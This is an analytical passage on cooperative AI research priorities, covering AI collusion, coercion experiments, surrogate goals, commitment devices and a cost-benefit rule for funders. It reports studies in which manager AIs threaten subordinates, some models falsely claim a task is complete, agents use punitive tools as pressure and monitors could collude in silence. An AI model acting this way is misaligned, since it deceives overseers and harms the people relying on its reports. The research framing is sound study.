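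Collusion is hard to detect, though. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) notes that models with similar designs and training data may act alike without any agreement. Investigators of a human cartel can look for minutes of a meeting, but AI systems may begin to collude without leaving comparable evidence. Monitoring strict enough to catch harmful coordination may also punish useful coordination.

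### Choosing which skills to improve

At the Cooperative AI Foundation's March 2022 seminar *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*, Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin argued that the field should handle these dangers by concentrating on skills that reliably improve social welfare and avoiding those that are dangerously useful for other purposes. They called this "differential progress on cooperative intelligence". It applies Bostrom's idea about the order in which technologies are developed to the skills within a single field.

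The Cooperative AI Foundation adopted the idea and wants to advance abilities that raise welfare in many situations, relative to abilities that also help with deception, manipulation or taking power from others. A staff member writes in *Cooperative AI* that newcomers are right to think the list of cooperative abilities sounds dangerous. But others are developing these abilities anyway, so the field should see its job as studying them and steering their development.

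Dafoe and colleagues suggest some skills that may favour cooperation over coercion. One is using messages that are free to send and that the listener can ignore. An agent that finds listening makes it worse off can stop, so such messages shouldn't hurt it for long, provided it notices the harm in time. A buyer who believes one lie about a rival bid may lose a great deal before learning to distrust the seller. The argument also doesn't apply to A's demand for 69, because A will fight whether or not B listens.

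Another suggestion is a trusted mediator. In the version Tewolde and colleagues tested, the mediator publishes in advance exactly what it will do, and each player can let it choose for them. For example, it could promise to cooperate if every player has delegated to it and to defect otherwise. Players then don't have to trust each other's word, and can't use the mediator to trap a player who stays out.

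Multilateral commitments, such as legal contracts, bind only those who sign. If the alternative is an even split, B won't sign a contract that gives A 69. A needs B's consent for a contract but can make a threat without it. This is a good reason to prefer research on joint contracts to research on better ways for one agent to make binding commitments alone.

But these safeguards protect the participants and do little for anyone else. An enforceable contract or a trusted mediator would help the two companies fix prices, and would also help a group of monitors coordinate on staying silent. A skill can therefore favour cooperation over coercion and still make exclusion and collusion worse. Researchers have to test a skill in situations that include outsiders before counting it as differential progress. When AI systems oversee each other, the outsiders are the people relying on them.

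### Can the two kinds of skill be separated?

The clearest evidence concerns models' disposition to coerce. *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management* describes a test in which a manager AI deals with a subordinate model that refuses to do a task. Anthropic's models never escalated to threats, while every other developer's models did. Grok and Gemini also lied that the task was complete. The difference between developers suggests that they can train a model not to coerce others without making it useless as a manager. However, some models showed more signs of knowing they were being tested when cast as managers, so they may behave differently in real work.

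*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) shows that how researchers define coercion can affect how much of it they find. In its experiments, one agent tried to get a second agent to approve something the second agent was reviewing. Two Claude models made threats in fewer than 1% of transcripts, but each used a punitive tool in about a quarter of them, nearly always to record the other agent's review as blocking a release. These reports may have been legitimate complaints or a way of applying pressure, but a test that looked only at the agents' messages would have missed them.

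The same study suggests that threats may not work very well on current models. When the assessing agent refused approval after a threat, it identified the coercion in 80% of cases and said in 77% that the threat had no bearing on its assessment. Agents gave approval after 943 threats, but none of their messages cited the threat as a reason. They might have approved without the threat, or been influenced by it without saying so.

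Developers can also change how an agent responds to threats without changing most of its other behaviour. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested the surrogate goals described earlier, using burnt money as the harmless target. For example, an extortionist dealing with a business's AI agent can threaten to burn $100 instead of threatening to spend it on advertisements attacking the business.

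The team built 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. Simply explaining surrogate goals to the model worked poorly, but a procedure with three separate prompts did much better. The model first decides whether a message contains a threat to burn money. If it does, the model rewrites it as the corresponding ordinary threat, then responds to the rewritten version in a fresh conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals. Other messages pass through unchanged, so the procedure can leave the rest of the agent's behaviour almost untouched. Further training worked about as well as this procedure but had more side effects, some of them strong.

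This reduces the damage from threats without making anyone better at issuing them, but it doesn't make extortion less frequent. The training experiments used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, though newer models should follow the three-prompt method more easily.

Changing the rules an agent acts under may be easier than separating its skills. Tewolde and colleagues had six models play four games in which selfish players fail to cooperate. Without any help cooperating, recent models consistently defected. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets nothing. If both players sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the other player 2, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating against a defector earns 2 instead of nothing. Each player then does better by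 cooperating, whatever the other does.

Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation of the four arrangements compared. Playing the same game repeatedly also helped, but much less when partners kept changing. Cooperation increased further in a simulated population where the more profitable models became more common. The models mostly gave self-interested reasons for their choices, so this result doesn't depend on making them kinder.

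This is good evidence that better institutions can increase cooperation without giving agents new coercive skills. But in these games the experiment enforced the contracts, and there were no outsiders for the players to exploit. Agents may also struggle to write fair contracts themselves. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) let agents negotiate their own terms and found that they performed poorly when their positions were unequal, which is also when the stronger side has the most to gain from making threats.

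There is much less evidence about whether the skills themselves can be separated. None of these experiments taught a model to cooperate better and then measured whether it also got better at extortion. Researchers are still working out how to measure coercive ability. The Cooperative AI Foundation has funded a project on this at Uppsala University for 2025–2026. According to the project's description, making commitments more credible helps with both coercion and cooperation.

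## When promoting cooperative AI is worth the acceleration

A funder considering a cooperative AI project can't wait until somebody has measured how far it will also make agents better at extortion. It can, however, put its guesses about benefits and costs in the same unit, percentage points of catastrophic risk, and compare them. On this approach, a project is worth doing if

Δ*q* × *v* − *h* > *δ* × *c*

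Here Δ*q* is how much the project adds to the probability that advanced AI systems are cooperative, *v* is how much lower the risk of catastrophe is if they are, and *h* is the risk the project adds from coercion, exclusion and collusion. On the right-hand side, *δ* is how many months sooner dangerous AI arrives because of the project, and *c* is the risk added by each of those months.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a project raises the probability of cooperative systems by 0.1 percentage points, and such systems would lower the risk by 5 percentage points. The project also brings dangerous AI forward by 0.01 months, or about seven hours, and each month of acceleration adds 0.1 points of risk. The project then lowers risk by 0.001 × 5 = 0.005 points through cooperation and adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 points through acceleration, so it passes if *h* is below 0.004.

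With *h* at zero, each of the other inputs could be wrong by a factor of five before the answer changed:

| Input | Value in the example | The project fails if this input alone is |
|---|---|---|
| Δ*q* | 0.1% | below 0.02% |
| *v* | 5 points | below 1 point |
| *δ* | 0.01 months | above 0.05 months (a day and a half) |
| *c* | 0.1 points per month | above 0.5 points per month |
| *h* | 0 | above 0.004 points |

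People disagree about *v* and *c* by much more than a factor of five, but both are roughly the same for every cooperative AI project, so a funder has to settle on them only once. When *h* is zero, only their ratio matters. In the example, *c*/*v* is 0.02, so to be worth promoting, a project must raise the probability that AI systems will be cooperative by at least two percentage points for each month of acceleration it causes.

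Δ*q* and *δ* differ from project to project. A funder can at least estimate *δ* by asking how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same gain. Δ*q* is harder to estimate, because predicting the behaviour of systems that don't exist yet from a model's behaviour in a fishing game takes several further guesses. Cooperativeness also comes in degrees, which a single probability doesn't capture.

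The harm *h* is about as hard to estimate as Δ*q*. If *h* is larger than Δ*q* × *v*, the project does more harm than good even if it doesn't accelerate AI at all.

Each of these inputs should be an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, and an unlikely outcome can dominate that average. Suppose a project has a 99% chance of moving the date by 0.001 months and a 1% chance of turning out like RLHF and moving it by five months. The average is just over 0.05 months, so the project fails the test, although it would almost certainly have been harmless. The benefit may be just as uneven, with most projects achieving nothing and a few achieving a lot.

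### What an ordinary grant can do

The size of a real grant gives some idea of which numbers are believable. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports a median grant of close to £150,000, or about $200,000 (*Research Grants 2025*, 2025). Habryka estimated that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200–500 billion. If progress is proportional to spending and the total is $300 billion a year, $200,000 buys 21 seconds of progress. To move the date by the seven hours in the example, each dollar of the grant would have to advance AI about 1,250 times as much as the average dollar.

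The example also assumes a large benefit. The Cooperative AI Foundation has a philanthropic commitment of $15 million, enough for 75 such grants. At 0.1% each, they would raise the probability of cooperative systems by 7.5 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from $15 million. If each grant instead adds 0.001%, the gain is 0.00005 points, and with *h* at zero the project is not worth the acceleration if it brings dangerous AI forward by more than about 22 minutes. For that to happen, each dollar of the grant would have to advance AI about 60 times as much as the average dollar.

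A grant to study how agents bargain probably doesn't come close to this threshold, but a cheap discovery that every developer adopts could easily exceed it. So for most grants in this field, *h* is a bigger worry than acceleration, and the main reason to consider acceleration is to identify the rare grant that does exceed the threshold.

### How strong does the case have to be?

Hendrycks and Mazeika support cooperative AI only within limits on its capabilities externalities. Such a limit is easier to apply than the break-even rule because it doesn't require estimates of *v* or *c*, but it can allow projects that do more harm than good and exclude projects that do more good than harm. Suppose the limit is 0.01 months, with *v* and *c* as before and *h* at zero. A project that shifts the date by 0.009 months and adds only 0.001% to the probability of cooperation is within the limit, although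 its harm is 18 times its benefit. A project that shifts the date by 0.1 months and adds 1% is at ten times the limit, although its benefit is five times its harm.

A limit on capabilities also does not address *h*, because a tool that makes an agent's threats believable may leave the underlying model's test scores unchanged.

Hendrycks and Mazeika don't expect every project to reduce risk directly. Accidents in complex systems have many indirect causes, such as a weak safety culture or safety features that cost too much to install, and research can help with those. A bargaining test might help mostly by getting developers into the habit of checking for extortion. This is a fair point, but such indirect benefits make Δ*q* even harder to estimate.

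Christiano weighs the harm from faster capabilities progress against the benefits of the research, as the break-even rule does. All else equal, he would choose the topic that accelerates capabilities least, but he puts the average externality at about 1% of the benefit of safety research, so it rarely affects his choice. The weakness of this standard is that the people making the estimates usually want to do the project. Their errors don't cancel out, because the projects that go ahead are disproportionately those whose benefits somebody has overestimated.

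Conjecture demanded overwhelming evidence for similar reasons: capabilities work is well rewarded, and one group can act alone. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* compares advancing capabilities to stealing. Most people accept that stealing may sometimes be necessary, but they would want much better evidence for it than for an ordinary decision.

A harmful project is more likely to go ahead when many groups can each decide alone to start it. Suppose ten groups could start a project that is slightly harmful on balance, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is beneficial. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 65%. If a stricter standard of evidence cuts each group's chance of error to 1%, this falls to about 10%.

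A stricter standard also stops good projects. Suppose it lowers the chance that each group approves a good project from 80% to 30%. If ten groups could do the project, the chance that at least one does is still 97%. If only one group could, the chance is 30%. A stricter standard therefore mainly blocks good projects that are neglected, and cooperative AI has many of these.

The point about rewards depends on who is doing the work. Shah advised a commenter who supported Conjecture's stricter standard to find out what motivates other alignment researchers before telling them how to act. Shah suggested that many would mention discomfort at contributing to a problem that could end humanity, or a taste for philosophical and mathematical puzzles. Shah also disliked burden-of-proof arguments and wanted people to argue for their claims directly. In a separate reply to Shah, Conjecture said that alignment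 researchers are part of the wider world too, and that many people in their circles work for companies building advanced AI. Conjecture's point is much stronger for a company that sells negotiating agents than for a university group that studies how such agents get cheated.

Conjecture wrote its standard for people who advance capabilities on purpose. If it applied to every side effect, it would stop all cooperative AI research, since nobody has overwhelming evidence about Δ*q*. Suppose "overwhelming" means that the benefit minus *h* must be at least ten times the acceleration cost. The first example fails this test even if *h* is zero, because its benefit is only five times the cost. It would pass if the shift were below 0.005 months (just under four hours).

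A tenfold margin makes sense for work that is profitable and that many groups could do, because over-optimism does the most damage there. For other work, it is enough to weigh the benefits against the drawbacks, provided someone other than the applicant checks the numbers.

### Four kinds of project

Measuring cooperation is the easiest work to justify, because a test rarely makes a model more capable. Developers may still train towards the test, though, and a realistic simulated market built to test agents can also be used to train them. The benefit depends on what the test rewards. If it scores only the agents' total payoff, an agent that gives in to every threat gets full marks.

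In its *Guidelines for Benchmarks and Evaluations* (2025), the Cooperative AI Foundation therefore tells applicants to consider whether others can exploit an agent and how it copes with different kinds of partner. Applicants must also explain why AI progress won't soon make the test too easy. They may build deliberately uncooperative agents to see whether a test detects them, as long as the bad traits could plausibly arise in realistic training. The foundation also invites research on whether particular capabilities help or harm cooperation on balance. Such a study estimates *h*, so it could improve decisions about many other projects.

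Training general negotiation skill is much harder to justify. It draws on planning, persuasion and modelling other people, which are useful for many other tasks, including manipulation. Companies will also pay for good negotiators. If they would soon do the same work, the project's *δ* is small, but so are its Δ*q* and *h*, so commercial interest doesn't justify a project that would otherwise not be worth doing.

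Few owners would use a delegate trained to maximise everyone's combined payoff, though such training may seem safer. Suppose two delegates dispute a prize of 100, and a fight would leave them 60 between them. Every peaceful split adds up to 100, so a delegate that cares only about the total would accept 1 and let its rival have 99. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Technical and Methodological Guidelines* warn that projects of this kind are unlikely to get funding, because the Foundation wants methods that work for self-interested agents and don't require control over how everybody else trains theirs. A narrower project, such as teaching agents to recognise a different standard of fairness, has a better chance of passing than one that aims at negotiation in general.

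With commitment mechanisms, nearly everything depends on *h*. A protocol for signing contracts doesn't make a model reason better, so *δ* is probably tiny. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents* describes some neighbouring methods as potentially dual-use, including opponent-shaping, in which an agent influences how other agents learn. It is especially interested in methods that meet three conditions:

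- If everyone adopts the method, it very probably leads to high social welfare.
- If everyone has adopted it, nobody gains by abandoning it.
- It still works when some agents don't adopt it.

These conditions also help tell good commitments from bad ones. A delegate that binds itself to fight unless it gets 69 fails the first condition, because two such delegates fight and get 30 each. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to cooperate if and only if the other player does can meet all three. Two players who make this promise get 1 each, provided the mechanism lets both promises take effect together. If one player defects instead, the promise lets the other defect too, so both get 0 and the player who made the promise avoids losing 0.5.

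The first condition can even catch price-fixing, if researchers count the customers, who lost more in the earlier example than the companies gained.

Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the research agenda for a joint funding call in 2026, similarly favours commitments that depend on each other, limits on the authority an agent hands to a delegate, and revocation that others can verify. A commitment is worth little if the side that made it can revoke it alone. Requiring both sides' consent keeps commitments firm and still lets two delegates that have made incompatible demands withdraw them before they fight.

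Existing mechanisms also have practical faults. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) lists problems with privacy, integrity, and strategic behaviour by mediators or users. For example, a mediator that learns a buyer would pay up to 90 could sell this information to the seller. Fixing such faults raises Δ*q*, because agents' owners won't rely on a mechanism they can't trust.

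Training agents in competition is usually the worst option. Training against opponents that keep improving is a good way to produce strong general strategists, so *δ* can be large. Agents rewarded for beating each other may also learn spite, which would make Δ*q* negative. They may learn some teamwork, but other training can teach it with less risk.

Researchers can study competition between AI agents without using it to build better ones. The Cooperative AI Foundation has given £74,344 to a Center on Long-Term Risk project that studies how models acquire goals such as spite. The project examines whether a model is more likely to pick up a goal during reinforcement learning if its earlier training data contained more behaviour that fits the goal. If so, developers would know what to remove from that data. Where small models are enough to answer such a question, the study should have almost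 no effect on when powerful AI arrives.

### What to publish

Doing a project and publishing it are separate decisions, and most of the benefit and harm usually come from publication. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute decided to keep most of its new results internal unless it had a specific reason to release them. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried* quotes somebody involved, who later admitted that the policy had been too cautious. The institute had feared that its way of thinking would spread through other alignment researchers to OpenAI and speed up capabilities there, but in hindsight it lacked enough evidence for this and should have shared more.

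The post argues that such secrecy does far more harm than good. Researchers who can't talk freely do worse work, and the people building the most advanced systems can't use safety results they never see. Anyone who works out how to make a general intelligence safe will also learn something about how to build one, so avoiding every result with implications for capabilities may mean avoiding the most promising research. Voluntary caution also slows only the people who are already worried, a problem that a law restraining everybody would avoid.

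These are good arguments against secrecy as a default, but the post goes too far in advising most people to stop thinking about acceleration. A commenter defended deciding case by case. If an idea is important and anyone building powerful AI would have to discover it anyway, a safety researcher can keep quiet until somebody else publishes it, and then work on its consequences openly. Waiting avoids the acceleration and loses little, unless the safety work has to be finished before the idea becomes public. The commenter admitted that such decisions are stressful, and that one never finds out whether they were right.

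Sharing a result with a few trusted teams is an option between publishing it and telling nobody. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that publishing a method yields 0.005 points of benefit and brings dangerous AI forward by 0.02 months, which does 0.002 points of harm. The net gain over telling nobody is 0.003 points. If private sharing keeps 60% of the benefit and causes 10% of the acceleration, its net gain is 0.0028, so publishing is slightly better. If publishing would bring dangerous AI forward by 0.04 months instead, its net gain falls to 0.001, and private sharing is better because its net gain is still 0.0026.

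Another reason for openness in cooperative AI is that many of its methods work only if both sides know about them. A mediator has to publish its rules before anyone will delegate to it, and a counterpart can't trust a commitment device it can't inspect. Keeping a dangerous commitment mechanism secret to make it safe would therefore also make it useless. Researchers can withhold more when they publish tests. For example, if they measure how good models are at extortion, they can publish the scores but not the prompts that produced the most effective threats.

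### How funders word their criteria

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) set one of the clearest rules on this subject in *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a $20 million programme it ran with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The call excluded proposals that improve safety mainly as "a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics", such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. The last deadline was in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the call.

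NSF's wording restricts how a project may achieve safety but doesn't limit its capabilities externalities. It would exclude a project that made a model safer only by making it more accurate, but allow one that worked out how the model reasons, even if the findings turned out to be more useful to capabilities researchers. NSF explicitly welcomes work on reverse-engineering a model's internal logic. The rule is a good filter against relabelled capabilities work, but it wouldn't screen out a future safety technique that, like RLHF, also advances capabilities.

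The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Assessment Criteria* cover more of the break-even rule. They are impact, feasibility, neglectedness, risk and cost-effectiveness. Neglectedness depends on how likely very similar work is to happen soon without the grant, and proposals with significant commercial potential tend to score worse on it. For risk, reviewers consider whether a project might contribute to more dangerous systems and whether the applicants are managing that danger properly.

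Reviewers need to consider these two criteria together, because the funder of a neglected project is responsible for its harm as well as its benefits. The risks of such a project deserve a closer look than those of a project that three companies are about to finish.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Proposal Writing Guidelines* say that applicants should explain why they expect the overall effect on society to be positive. This is a cost-benefit standard, which requires far less than overwhelming evidence. The Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* set firmer limits, ruling out work aimed mainly at making agents more capable, including better at cooperating in general, unless it has a clear safety motivation. If the main result is a system that performs better and the safety analysis is an afterthought, the proposal is out of scope "regardless of framing". The topics list also excludes training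 individual agents to be more cooperative if the researchers test them only alone or in pairs, which would miss effects on a larger group.

In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced a joint fund of up to $10 million for research on the risks of many interacting agents. The Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists "philanthropic fit" among the selection criteria, meaning that a commercial solution is unlikely because of some failure of markets, coordination or incentives. Applications closed in August.

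None of these criteria requires an estimate of *δ*, which for most applicants would be too small to be worth working out. But a funder could reasonably also ask every applicant whether a company training the most advanced models would want to use the project's result if it succeeded completely, and for what. Applicants who answer that every such company would want to use it to make its models generally better should then have to estimate how much sooner dangerous AI would arrive.
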